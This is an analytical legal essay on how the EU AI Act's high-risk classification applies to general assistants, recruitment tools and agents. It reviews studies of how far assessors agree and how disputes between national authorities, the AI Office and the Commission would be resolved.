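Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A reseller that rebrands a hiring tool meets the first condition, although the Commission notes that a contract can allocate the duties differently. The third condition is the most relevant to general assistants.

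The original provider's duty to help the new one includes disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The duty does not apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one, and that exception may be easier to satisfy than paragraph 12. A prominent sentence in the contract could arguably be clear enough, even if the maker's advertisements prevented the same sentence from keeping the assistant out of the high-risk category. A maker that consistently excludes high-risk uses avoids both the high-risk duties and the duty to help customers who take them on. Those customers may be much smaller companies. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that model makers usually have more technical expertise and resources, while the businesses that build on their models know how people will use the system. An integrator,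 a company that combines other firms' products into one, can at least rely on the documentation that the maker of a general-purpose model must give to companies building on it.

It is also unclear what counts as changing a system's purpose. An employer that permanently connects an assistant to its applicant database has set it up for a new use. But an employee might also paste 30 CVs into the assistant once and ask for the best five, without changing the software. One authority could see a change of purpose in both cases, because Article 3(12) defines the purpose by what the original provider specified. Another could call the employee's request misuse of an unchanged system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

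Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell general agent platforms either to exclude high-risk uses by contract and by technical means, or to design for the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply. Otherwise, they argue, a customer's high-risk use could make the platform company responsible as a provider. This is sensible commercial advice, but its legal basis is less certain because it relies on reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Commission places outside a system's intended purpose. Foreseeable misuse affects how the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, but it is a weaker reason for classifying a system as high-risk.

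### A shortlisting service built from four parts

Suppose a model company sells a general assistant built on its own model. An Irish integrator connects the assistant to a parser that turns CVs into database entries, a script that ranks applicants, and a tool that emails them. The integrator sells the result under its own name as a shortlisting service to an employer in Denmark.

| What an authority assesses | Probable answer |
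|---|---|
| The model alone | Not an AI system, so not high-risk |
| The CV parser alone | Exempt if it only organises information for recruiters to search |
| The ranking script alone | High-risk if it is AI; outside the Act if it only applies rules that people wrote |
| The email tool alone | Exempt if it only acknowledges applications |
| The whole service | High-risk |

The answers for the parser, the email tool and an AI ranking script follow examples in the European Commission's draft.

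The integrator is the provider of a high-risk system because it sells the service for recruitment. The exemption does not apply, since ranking applicants involves profiling them. The employer is a deployer.

Whether the model company has supplied a high-risk system depends on its own materials. If they consistently exclude recruitment, the assistant it supplied is not high-risk, and the integrator has given that assistant a new purpose. If the company's website shows the assistant choosing the best candidates for a job, the assistant is probably already high-risk. Both companies could then have a provider's duties, the model company for the assistant and the integrator for the shortlisting service.

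Each of the following changes starts from this original arrangement.

Suppose the ranking script only adds up points under a recruiter's rules, two for a degree and one for each year of experience. An authority that assessed the parts separately might find nothing high-risk, since the parser is exempt and the script is not AI. But the script can only score the facts that the AI passes to it, so if the parser misses four years of experience, the applicant loses four points and perhaps an interview. The integrator could reply that paragraph 75 concerns combinations of "several AI systems", and that the script is not an AI system. However, the assistant and the parser are both AI, and their output determines the ranking. The stronger view is that the service as a whole is an AI system that filters applicants, and is therefore high-risk.

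Suppose the integrator removes the script, and the assistant only files CVs in a database for recruiters to search. The Commission would exempt software like this, but a general assistant would probably also answer if a recruiter typed "who are the five strongest applicants?" The integrator has a good case for the exemption if it blocks such questions and says so in its instructions. If it allows them and advertises that recruiters can "ask anything", evaluating candidates is arguably part of the assistant's purpose.

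Whether the email tool is part of the high-risk system depends on what it sends. If it confirms receipt of every application, it is separable from the ranking and falls outside the system. If it automatically rejects everyone ranked below twentieth place, it carries out the decision and is part of the system.

The employer's role changes if it buys the general assistant and connects the tools itself. If the model company consistently excluded recruitment from the assistant's uses, the employer has changed the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider. If the model company promoted the assistant for hiring, the company is already the provider of a high-risk system. The employer may then be only its deployer, though it might become a provider if connecting the tools amounted to a substantial modification. Two employers could therefore build the same workflow and have different duties because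 their suppliers advertised the assistant differently.

An applicant's use of the assistant to adapt a CV to a job advertisement is outside Annex III because, according to the Commission, the applicant starts and controls the process and the employer has no part in it. Only the employer's use is recruitment, even though the assistant may compare the same CV with the same job description in both cases.

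### When the agent chooses the steps

Somebody deliberately connected a ranking script in the shortlisting service, but agents can also choose their own steps. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to keep an inbox under control, and the agent starts archiving the weaker job applications before the manager has read them. Nannini and colleagues list managing, prioritising and archiving email as typical tasks of a personal assistant, a kind of agent to which only the Act's transparency duties normally apply. But prioritising email in this inbox involves filtering job applicants.

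The provider must classify the agent before selling it, when it cannot know what every inbox will contain. An authority that starts from the instructions would see email software, but one that starts from the agent's activity logs would see a recruitment filter and might conclude from paragraph 12 that the provider should have excluded this use. The provider has the better argument if it described the agent specifically as an email organiser, because classification depends on the intended purpose. Rejected applicants would then lack the protection of the high-risk rules, unless the manager's employer has become the provider by changing the agent's purpose. It probably has not if nobody there asked the agent to sort applications.

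Gardhouse and colleagues see this as a basic mismatch. They argue that agents weaken the Act's assumptions that people can define a system's limits when they deploy it, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company has a clear role. Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about applying the existing rules. They recommend that providers begin with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This would help with the shortlisting service, because the inventory would include a ranking script and a list of applicants. For the office agent, it would include only permission to read and archive email, unless the provider also considered who might write to the inbox.

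They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts after deployment in ways nobody can trace. The classification would therefore determine whether a company could lawfully sell such an agent.

### What the AI Office decides

Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the AI Office supervises the model company's assistant because the company made both the model and the assistant. National authorities supervise the Irish integrator's shortlisting service, because the integrator licensed the model, and they also supervise the Danish employer. The European Union's legislators explain in the recitals to the 2026 amendments that the AI Office already supervises the models, and that widening its powers over systems should make supervision more coherent.

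The integrator could come under the AI Office's supervision by becoming a model provider itself. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's non-binding guidelines treat a company as a provider if it modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few companies that fine-tune a large model for recruitment would use close to that much.

This arrangement removes one source of disagreement about the assistant, because a single body, rather than each of the 27 EU countries, decides whether the model company has sold a high-risk system.

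But the arrangement creates a new dispute over which authority is in charge, because the answer can depend on the classification. Suppose the Danish employer uses the assistant to rank applicants. If the assistant was already high-risk when sold, the model company is the provider and the AI Office supervises the company. If the employer made it high-risk by changing its purpose, the employer is the provider. The Danish authority would probably supervise the employer, since the recitals leave deployers outside the model company's group under national control. But the model company still developed both the model and the assistant, and Article 75 gives the AI Office power over "the providers of those systems", which, read literally, could include an employer that has just become a provider.

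The two authorities may also interpret the same advertisements differently. The Danish authority might think the model company promoted the assistant for hiring, but it cannot take enforcement action against the company. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request describing the facts and the suspected breach. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, but may decline to act if it gives reasons. Article 75 has no provision on whether a refusal binds the Danish authority when it deals with the employer. The authority might still conclude that the assistant is high-risk and that the employer has failed to meet a deployer's duties, even though the AI Office considers the assistant not high-risk.

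The AI Office can also affect cases that stay with national authorities. If the Irish authority cannot finish investigating the shortlisting service because it lacks information about the licensed model, it can ask the AI Office for help. Within 30 days, the AI Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant. This gives the Irish authority better evidence about how the model works, but the authority still decides whether to assess the ranking script alone or the whole service.

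## How often do assessors disagree about the same system?

No published study appears to have compared how different national authorities classify the same AI system. The evidence comes from researchers, companies and auditors, and most of it does not measure disagreement directly, which would require several people to classify the same systems independently. If a single assessor marks a system "unclear", the rules or the product description were hard to apply, but a second assessor might have marked it the same way. If organisations classify their own systems, each system usually gets only one classification.

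### Agreement by chance

Even a direct comparison can mislead, because two people who guess will sometimes give the same answer. Suppose two assessors classify the same 100 systems, each calls 20 of them high-risk, and they give the same answer for 80. If each had picked 20 systems at random, the chance of both picking a given system would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the chance of neither picking it would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They would have agreed on about 68 systems, so the assessors agreed on only about 12 more than expected from guessing.

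A common correction, Cohen's kappa, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The low value in this example reflects real disagreement about which systems are high-risk. The assessors agreed that 70 systems were not high-risk, but they agreed on only 10 of the 30 that at least one of them called high-risk. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance agreement and can be used with larger groups of assessors.

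### Several assessors, the same systems

The most direct test so far covers only two systems. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) evaluates software that reads a system's documentation and proposes a risk level. Five AI ethics experts from Brazilian and Finnish universities saw the software's answer before giving their own.

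All five experts classed a tool that ranks CVs as high-risk. They disagreed about the other system, which marks out structures in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. Three called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell. Only three of the ten possible pairs of experts agreed about the scan software, compared with all ten for the CV tool.

The disputed criterion was biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into categories by their biometric data. The Act lists it as high-risk and bans some forms of it. Two experts said the documentation alone did not support applying this criterion to the scan software. One of them still answered "high-risk", so the experts who chose that category did not all accept the same reason for it.

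The researchers chose the scan software because the fact that decided its category was contestable, so the 30% agreement on it does not estimate how often assessors would agree in general. The experts were also not lawyers, and seeing the assessment software's answer first may have drawn them towards it. For the hiring tool, the assessment software found no value for 38 of the 44 facts it looked for, yet the experts were unanimous, probably because a system's use in recruitment nearly settles its classification.

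The same experts also rated 37 compliance requirements that the software had written. In 91% of the pairs of correctness ratings, the two experts agreed on whether the requirement passed, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.13, slightly worse than chance. Nearly every score was a 4 or a 5 out of 5, so random high scores would have matched about as often, and the ratings could not be used to tell the better requirements from the weaker ones. A study of classification would have the same problem if nearly all its systems were obviously high-risk.

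Language models have made a much larger comparison possible. For appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study by a German non-profit organisation, five models from different companies classified the products of 628 German AI startups. They worked from descriptions that an OpenAI model had compiled from the web, and the most common answer won. Two human reviewers then checked each result, and if either rejected it, they discussed the case and chose the final label. The institute counted only the highest-risk product of each startup. It set aside 69 startups that it could not classify and compared the models' vote with the final label for the other 559:

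| Final label | Models voted high-risk | Models voted transparency duties only | Models voted low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties only | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The models' answers matched the final label for 501 startups, or 89.6%. Given how often each category came up, chance would have produced about 35% agreement, so kappa is about 0.84. That is high, but the reviewers started from the models' answers, which probably raised the agreement. The table also doesn't show how often the two reviewers disagreed with each other, which would be a better guide to what two authorities might do.

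In 55 of the 58 mismatches, the models had voted high-risk and the reviewers chose a lower category. The reviewers overturned 28% of the models' high-risk votes but never moved a startup up into the high-risk category. The overall agreement rate of nearly 90% hides this, because most of the matches are startups that neither the models nor the reviewers classified as high-risk. The institute left out the Article 6(3) exemption and finished before the European Commission published its draft guidelines, so the figures do not cover disputes about, for example, whether a task is preparatory.

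*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested a language model on generated scenarios, each with a fixed correct answer. The model did better on prohibited and high-risk systems than on the lower-risk categories. Because the test measures accuracy against one set of labels, it cannot show whether two competent lawyers would have chosen those labels.

People can also read the Act differently when they aren't assessing a product. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters separately sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into categories, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69. They agreed most about duties to produce documents and least about which requirements concern risks specific to AI (kappa 0.61), which takes more judgement to decide. All four had similar professional backgrounds, and according to the paper, their agreement is evidence of consistency,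 not of a correct reading. A mixed group of lawyers, engineers and regulators might well agree less.

### Systems that one assessor could not classify

The 69 startups that the appliedAI Institute set aside make up 11% of its sample. For some, the available information lacked a detail that an authority could ask for. One company tracked people's movements on video, but its public description did not make clear whether the system could also identify them. In other cases, the classification depended on the customer. Software that predicts the condition of lithium-ion batteries could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure or in a regulated product. The reviewers also had trouble classifying staff-planning tools, which might be low-risk if they use expected customer numbers but high-risk if they use employees' characteristics.

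Earlier reviews applied drafts of the Act, so they are mainly of historical interest. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI judged 18% of AI systems high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The sample contained 106 systems, according to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), so about 42 were unclear. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. This range reflects one organisation's uncertainty, not how often two assessors would have disagreed.

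appliedAI Institute for Europe notes that the database consists mainly of industrial systems, that missing details caused some of the unclear results, and that the 2023 analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption. The drop from 40% unclear in 2023 to 11% in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the final Act is easier to apply. The samples were different, and in the later study the reviewers resolved disputed cases by choosing the "most reasonable" category, which may have turned some doubtful cases into definite answers.

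In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) applied the Commission's first draft, from April 2021, to AI products and projects listed on a German online platform. They classified these jointly with experts in computer science and law, so the study gives no rate of disagreement. They concluded that the Act would regulate only about 30% of the products and projects, a figure not limited to high-risk systems, and that it was often unclear whether certain provisions applied. They caution that the list was not representative.

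*Self-Service or Not?* gives a better idea of which questions cause trouble under the Act's final text. Its researchers turned the Act's tests into an online questionnaire and had 78 employees of a large industrial company each use it to classify a system from their own work. The researchers watched 11 of them, and the other 67 worked alone. Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question about whether other EU product law covers the system and requires an outside assessment, which is hard to answer without detailed knowledge of each law.

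The 11 employees observed in the study found the term "safety component" particularly difficult. When checking their systems against the Act's bans, several also considered how somebody might misuse the system instead of its intended use, and often misclassified it as a result. This mistake could easily lead two people to classify the same system differently, but the study could not test this because the employees did not classify each other's systems.

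### Dutch government bodies classify their own systems

Dutch government bodies have already had to estimate how the Act would classify their software. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations listed 433 systems they were using, were testing or had abandoned. The Court concluded that the organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

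According to the full Dutch version, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the organisations had assessed the risks of 132 of the 287 systems still in use or on trial. They had not assessed 81, and did not know whether anyone had assessed the remaining 74. The Court's headline figure of more than half, 155 systems, combines these last two groups, so some of the 155 may have been assessed. A third of the systems that the organisations considered high-risk had no assessment.

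The organisations expected 155 of the 287 systems to count as minimal-risk, 60 as limited-risk (subject only to transparency duties) and 30 as high-risk. They could not give a category for the other 42. The Court identified an incentive to choose a low category, because lighter duties follow. But it relied on what the organisations reported and did not check their classifications, so it did not show that any of them had acted on that incentive.

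One of the Court's examples is close to a direct comparison. Three organisations used AI to compare fingerprints. One classified its system as minimal-risk, one as limited-risk and one as high-risk. The Court cautions that they may have used the systems for different purposes. Confirming a visitor's identity is a different use from identifying an unknown suspect, so all three classifications could be right.

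The organisations' comments suggest that some of the differences were real disagreements. One organisation considered its system minimal-risk but knew that others interpreted the Act differently, and it planned to discuss the system with them. Another had provisionally classified advanced image and text processing as limited-risk, and AI that was relatively simple or had no effect outside the organisation as minimal-risk. The Act does not define either category by technical sophistication, and the organisation expected some of its answers to change once it classified the systems properly.

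In its audit, the Court also avoided much of the dispute about what counts as AI by including only software that learns from data and telling organisations to leave out simple rule-based systems. A points table written by officials would not have appeared among the 433 systems, even if some authorities would call it AI.

In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government agreed that systems like these need a proper risk assessment and pointed to methods that organisations could already use. No later audit appears to have checked whether organisations used them.

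### New York employers decide whether a law covers them

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent audit of race and gender bias and to tell applicants about the tool. But the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and correctly reach different conclusions about whether the law applies, because they give its scores different weight.

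Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check 391 employers for evidence of compliance with Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. An employer with no audit on its website might have ignored the law, but it might also use no such tool or have decided that the law did not cover its tool. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

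Self-classification may also have made the published results look better than results overall. Nearly all the audits reported a disparate-impact ratio above 0.8, a rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. Employers with lower ratios had good reason not to publish their audits, since doing so could expose them to a lawsuit much more expensive than the city's fines. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later searched for every public audit up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, with only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, represented.

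Researchers could face the same problem in the EU, because hiring software having no entry in the EU database would not show whether its provider had classified it correctly.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, found the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff repeated some of the city's checks. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city agency found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

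In this rare case, two public bodies examined the same material and reached very different results. But they were checking whether companies had met the law's requirements, not whether the law covered their tools. The state auditors were also looking for things the city had missed, so two authorities doing routine checks might differ less.

According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble finding breaches by employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and applicants who do not know that software has screened them have little reason to complain.

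## What happens when national authorities disagree?

Articles 79 to 81 of the AI Act set out a procedure for disagreements between countries, but it starts only when an authority restricts a product. If an authority accepts a provider's classification, other countries cannot formally challenge that decision. The 2026 amendments left all three articles unchanged.

### One tool, two answers

Suppose the Irish company launches a new hiring tool in January 2028, just after the Annex III rules start to apply. The tool copies each CV into a table and ticks every requirement in the job advertisement that the applicant seems to meet, but it does not rank anyone. The company documents its view that this is only a preparatory task, claims the Article 6(3) exemption, registers the tool in the EU database and sells it in Ireland, Italy and Denmark.

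The company asks the Irish authority for advice, which national authorities may give under Article 70(8). The Irish authority agrees that the tool is exempt, because recruiters still read the table and choose whom to interview. Then a rejected applicant in Milan complains to the Italian authority, as anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may do under Article 85. The Italian authority finds that recruiters sort the table by the number of ticks. It concludes that the tool evaluates applicants and therefore profiles them, which rules out the exemption.

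Italy has the better argument if the software judges whether somebody has "strong leadership experience". If it only checks whether a CV mentions a driving licence, the Irish view is easier to defend.

The time limits below come from Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act.

| Stage | Time limit | Effect outside Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Italy reviews the exemption (Article 80) | None for the review; Italy sets the company's deadline | The company must correct every copy on the EU market |
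| Italy bans the tool (Article 79(5)) | Italy must notify the others "without undue delay" | None yet |
| Other authorities or the Commission may object (Article 79(7) and (8)) | Three months from receiving the notification | If nobody objects, other countries must restrict the tool too |
| The Commission decides (Article 81) | Six months from the same notification | If it upholds the ban, every country must restrict the tool |

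For practices that the Act bans outright, the last two limits are 30 and 60 days.

Under Article 80, the Italian authority must base its review on the conditions in Article 6(3) and on the Commission's guidelines. This gives the guidelines more weight than their non-binding status suggests, especially since the Commission also decides any later dispute under Article 81. An authority that departs from the guidelines can expect to lose such a dispute unless it persuades the Commission to change its mind.

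Suppose Italy finds on 1 March 2028 that the tool is high-risk. It must order the company to comply and, because the tool is also used elsewhere, inform the Commission and the other member states. Article 80 sets no maximum for the company's deadline, whereas an ordinary review under Article 79 allows at most 15 working days. Italy gives the company two months, and the company does nothing.

Italy then bans the tool, and the other countries receive its notification on 15 May. The notification must include the company's arguments as well as Italy's evidence, so the Irish authority can see whether Italy relied on different facts. It must also indicate the kind of breach, but Article 79(6) does not list misclassification as an option, so Italy would probably report that a high-risk system had failed to meet the requirements for such systems.

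Ireland has until 15 August to object. If neither the Commission nor any national authority objects, the ban counts as justified, and Article 79(9) requires the other authorities to restrict the tool in their own markets. The stricter country's decision therefore prevails by default, and the Irish authority would have to act against a tool it had told the company was exempt.

If Ireland objects on the last day, the Commission has only three months left, because its six months also started on 15 May. It must consult the Italian authority and the company, and decide by 15 November whether the ban is justified. If it decides against Italy, Italy must lift the ban. Until the Commission decides, the tool can remain banned in Italy and on sale in Ireland, because none of the three articles suspends a ban during the review. Article 81 has no rule for a late decision.

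The Commission's decision might not settle the classification. The Commission has to judge whether the national measure is justified, so it could find that a complete ban went too far without deciding whether the tool was high-risk. That is less likely in this example, because Ireland and Italy disagree mainly about the classification.

Article 80 provides for fines if the provider misses the authority's deadline or if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. To impose the second kind of fine, the authority needs evidence of the company's motive, and the Irish advice would help the company show that it acted in good faith. However, Article 99 also allows fines for breaching a provider's duties in general.

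### Disagreements that never reach the Commission

If the company removes the ticks within the two months, Italy has no reason to impose a ban that Ireland could object to. But Article 80(5) still obliges the company to correct the tool throughout the EU. One strict authority can therefore change a product in all 27 countries without the Commission or any other authority ruling on the classification.

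Italy would find this hard to enforce abroad. Its powers to ban or withdraw the tool cover only the Italian market, and the Irish authority is unlikely to pursue a company it thinks has done nothing wrong. The company might quietly keep the ticks in the Irish version, at some legal risk. It could also challenge the Italian order in an Italian court, which could refer the question to the Court of Justice.

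The procedure is even less useful against an authority that is too lenient. If Denmark believes Ireland was wrong to accept the exemption, it cannot send Ireland's decision to the Commission under Article 81, because Ireland has taken no restrictive measure. Denmark can only open its own review, which will lead to a Commission decision only if Denmark restricts the tool and somebody objects.

Article 80 may also exclude some providers that think their systems are not high-risk. Its heading refers to systems classified by the provider as non-high-risk "in application of Annex III", but its first paragraph mentions only those classified that way under Article 6(3). Suppose the company claims that Annex III does not cover its software because it only compares documents. An authority that followed the first paragraph would have to use Article 79 instead, which requires sufficient reason to think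 that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Possible discrimination against applicants would probably be enough, but the authority would have a weaker case if it suspected only that the company had skipped some paperwork.

The company could also argue that the tool is not an AI system. Both articles cover only AI systems, so the Italian authority would have to settle that question before using either article. If it then banned the tool, Ireland could object that the Act did not apply, and the Commission would probably have to interpret Article 3(1) to decide the case. Article 81 could therefore produce a decision on whether a points table or a logistic regression is an AI system, but only after one country had restricted such a product.

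### Coordination without a lead authority

Under the GDPR, one lead authority normally handles a company's cross-border case together with the others concerned. The AI Act has no general equivalent, although the AI Office has sole charge of some systems.

The difference arises because the Act is modelled on EU product law. Article 79 takes its definition of a risky product from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, under which each authority protects its own market wherever the manufacturer is based. This works well for a kettle that gives electric shocks, because the danger arises where people use it and a laboratory can confirm the fault. It works less well for classification, because no laboratory test can show whether a tick is an evaluation. Under this approach, an Irish authority cannot shield an Irish company from Italian enforcement, but no national authority can give the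 company a clearance that holds in all 27 countries either.

In a recital to the 2026 amendments, the legislators call on the Commission and national authorities to avoid "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". The Act gives them several ways to coordinate, but none binds an authority that disagrees.

The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, can issue opinions and recommendations, and it has a subgroup where market surveillance authorities can compare cases. Ireland and Italy could discuss the ticks there before Italy imposed a ban. If they still disagreed, the Board could not decide between them, and Articles 79 to 81 give it no vote or formal role.

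Joint investigations are of limited use here. Article 74(11) allows authorities and the Commission to propose them for categories of high-risk system that present a serious risk in two or more countries. Ireland could reply that the tool is not high-risk, and the authorities would then have to agree on its classification before investigating jointly.

Under Article 84, the Commission must designate testing centres that give independent technical advice when an authority, the Board or the Commission asks for it. A centre could establish how the tool awards a tick, for example whether it matches words or predicts suitability from past hiring decisions. This would help if Ireland and Italy disagreed about the facts, and might narrow the legal dispute too.

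The EU database helps authorities find systems that providers claim are exempt, but the 2026 amendments made it less informative. To make registration simpler and more proportionate, legislators stopped requiring providers to summarise why they consider a system exempt or list the countries where they sell it. The entry still gives the provider, the product, its purpose, its status and the condition for exemption that the provider relies on. The Italian authority could therefore see that the company claimed its tool performed a preparatory task, but not why, or whether anyone in Italy could buy it. Because authorities can still request the full assessment once they find a doubtful case, the main effect of the change is to make such cases harder to find.

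The database also has no field for an authority's opinion. Unless the Irish authority told other national authorities that it had already considered the tool and accepted the exemption, the Italian authority would not know.

### How countries divide supervision

Governments have chosen different kinds of bodies to enforce the Act. Germany has divided enforcement between the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, and BaFin, the financial supervisor. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 makes the national cybersecurity agency the market surveillance authority, but leaves AI in finance to the supervisors of banks, securities markets and insurers. The draft Dutch law would have the data protection authority oversee high-risk uses. Ireland announced in September 2025 that it would divide the work among 15 existing bodies.

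The hiring tool could therefore come before a network regulator in Germany, a cybersecurity agency in Italy and a data protection authority in the Netherlands. All three would apply the same Article 6(3). But the data protection authority has years of experience with the GDPR's definition of profiling, which the AI Act also uses, so it might recognise profiling in a row of ticks sooner than the cybersecurity agency would. This is a plausible source of disagreement, but nobody can test it until the authorities have cases to decide.

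Germany's division of supervision also shows how two authorities in one country could classify the same system differently. According to PYMNTS's *German Financial Regulator BaFin to Monitor Banks’ AI Use*, BaFin will supervise AI that financial companies use "in direct connection with regulated financial activities". Suppose a credit agency sells the same logistic regression score to a bank, which uses it to approve loans, and to an electricity supplier, which uses it to decide who must pay in advance. BaFin would supervise the bank's use, and the Bundesnetzagentur would probably supervise the supplier's. If BaFin adopted the broad reading of paragraph 42 and the Bundesnetzagentur the narrow one, the score would be outside the Act at the bank and high-risk at the supplier.

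Article 81 probably would not resolve that dispute, because the procedure is designed for disputes between countries. Article 79(8) refers to a measure by an authority "of another Member State". Article 81 itself refers to an objection by a member state's authority to a measure by "another market surveillance authority", which, read alone, could include one in the same country. Germany would have to settle the dispute through coordination between the two authorities or in its courts.

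Jens Obermöller, BaFin's director-general for technology risks, said in July 2026 that BaFin would examine only a sample of the AI applications that many financial institutions use. It now monitors transparency, banned practices and AI literacy, and will start monitoring high-risk systems in December 2027. A bank whose score is not in the sample might not learn for years whether BaFin agrees with its classification.

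An equality body could also disagree with a market surveillance authority. Suppose the Irish equality body suspects that the hiring tool gives fewer ticks to women who have taken maternity leave. If the documentation it obtains under Article 77 is not enough, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing. But it can request testing only of a "high-risk AI system", so an authority that considers the tool exempt could refuse, even though the test might reveal that the tool does the kind of evaluation that makes it high-risk. The equality body could still use its powers under discrimination law, which the 2026 amendments expressly preserve.

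Some countries were not yet ready to take part in disagreements between national authorities. Denmark still had no authority in August 2026. If the Future of Privacy Forum's list that summer was complete, 19 countries had neither notified the Commission of a contact point nor had a notification pending. Some of them may still have had an authority, since a government can appoint one before it notifies the Commission, and BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, was already describing its new duties in July.

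A country without an authority in place cannot review a claimed exemption or object when another country bans a product, so the three months would pass without an objection from that country. The Commission could still object.

### Have authorities decided any cases?

No authority has yet been able to make a binding decision that an Annex III system is high-risk. Article 80, which enforces Article 6, has applied since 2 August 2026, but the legislators postponed Article 6 itself to 2 December 2027. Even if an authority banned a system and notified the others within a month of that date, the Commission would have until about July 2028 to decide on an objection.

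Since August 2026, however, an authority may have had to decide whether a product is an AI system, for example in a case about a banned practice or a chatbot that did not identify itself as a machine. The public might not hear of such a decision, because Articles 79 to 81 do not require national authorities to publish their decisions. They require an authority to inform the Commission, the other member states and, in some cases, a notified body or the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. The AI Office, by contrast, must publish its decisions on non-compliance, with the company's name and any penalty. A lack of published national decisions would therefore be weak evidence that authorities had made none.

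The Dutch inspectorate's finding that OxRec is a high-risk AI system does not fill the gap, because the inspectorate published it before August 2026 and was not acting as a market surveillance authority.

### The Bulgarian cases at the Court of Justice

Courts have moved faster than the authorities. The Sofia District Court has sent the Court of Justice questions about the AI Act in two disputes. Smith, a writer on AI standards, believes these disputes are the first to invoke the Act's substantive provisions before any EU court.

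The first, case C-806/24, began when the mobile operator Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over an unpaid phone bill. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees gave him a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. In November 2024, the court sent 17 questions, which appear in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). The court asks, among other things, whether it can demand the source code and whether a judge can review an automated bill. Seven questions refer to the AI Act, and the other ten concern consumer law, including whether Yettel may base a termination fee on the standard monthly price when the customer signed up at a lower promotional price.

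None of the 17 questions is directly about whether the billing software is an AI system or high-risk, although the customer's argument depends on both. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that Article 86 covers only decisions based on the output of a high-risk system. Billing is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. If the software only multiplies minutes and gigabytes by prices that people have set, recital 12 probably also excludes it from the definition of an AI system. The Court could reject the Article 86 argument because the software is not high-risk, without deciding whether it is an AI system.

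Covington expected a judgment by mid-2026. Both Bulgarian cases were still undecided on 25 May, according to Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026). Smith argued that neither could yet succeed under Article 86 and that both had structural problems besides timing.

The second case, C-245/25, is directly about classification. In a dispute between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins, an expert used software to help write a report for the court. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the software was not meant for the EU market, and the expert adapted it to European standards and checked its calculations. The first of the court's ten questions is whether such software is high-risk under point 8 of Annex III, which covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law.

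MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (January 2026) is very probably about C-245/25, not a third case. It describes questions about software that simulates road accidents from data entered by an expert. The two questions it summarises match the first two in C-245/25, including an unusual one about whether EU cartel rules stop a court from relying on software made for another market. A road accident would also explain why two insurers are in dispute. EU Law Radar's description of the software as doing actuarial arithmetic fits less well, but that phrase comes from its commentary, not from the court's questions. EU Law Radar lists C-245/25 as pending.

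EU Law Radar expects the software to fall outside point 8 on a literal reading, because an expert is not a judicial authority. It also sees an argument for the opposite answer, by analogy with the SCHUFA case. The Court there looked past the formal division between the agency that produced a score and the lender that relied on it, so the expert's software might be high-risk if the judge draws strongly on its output.

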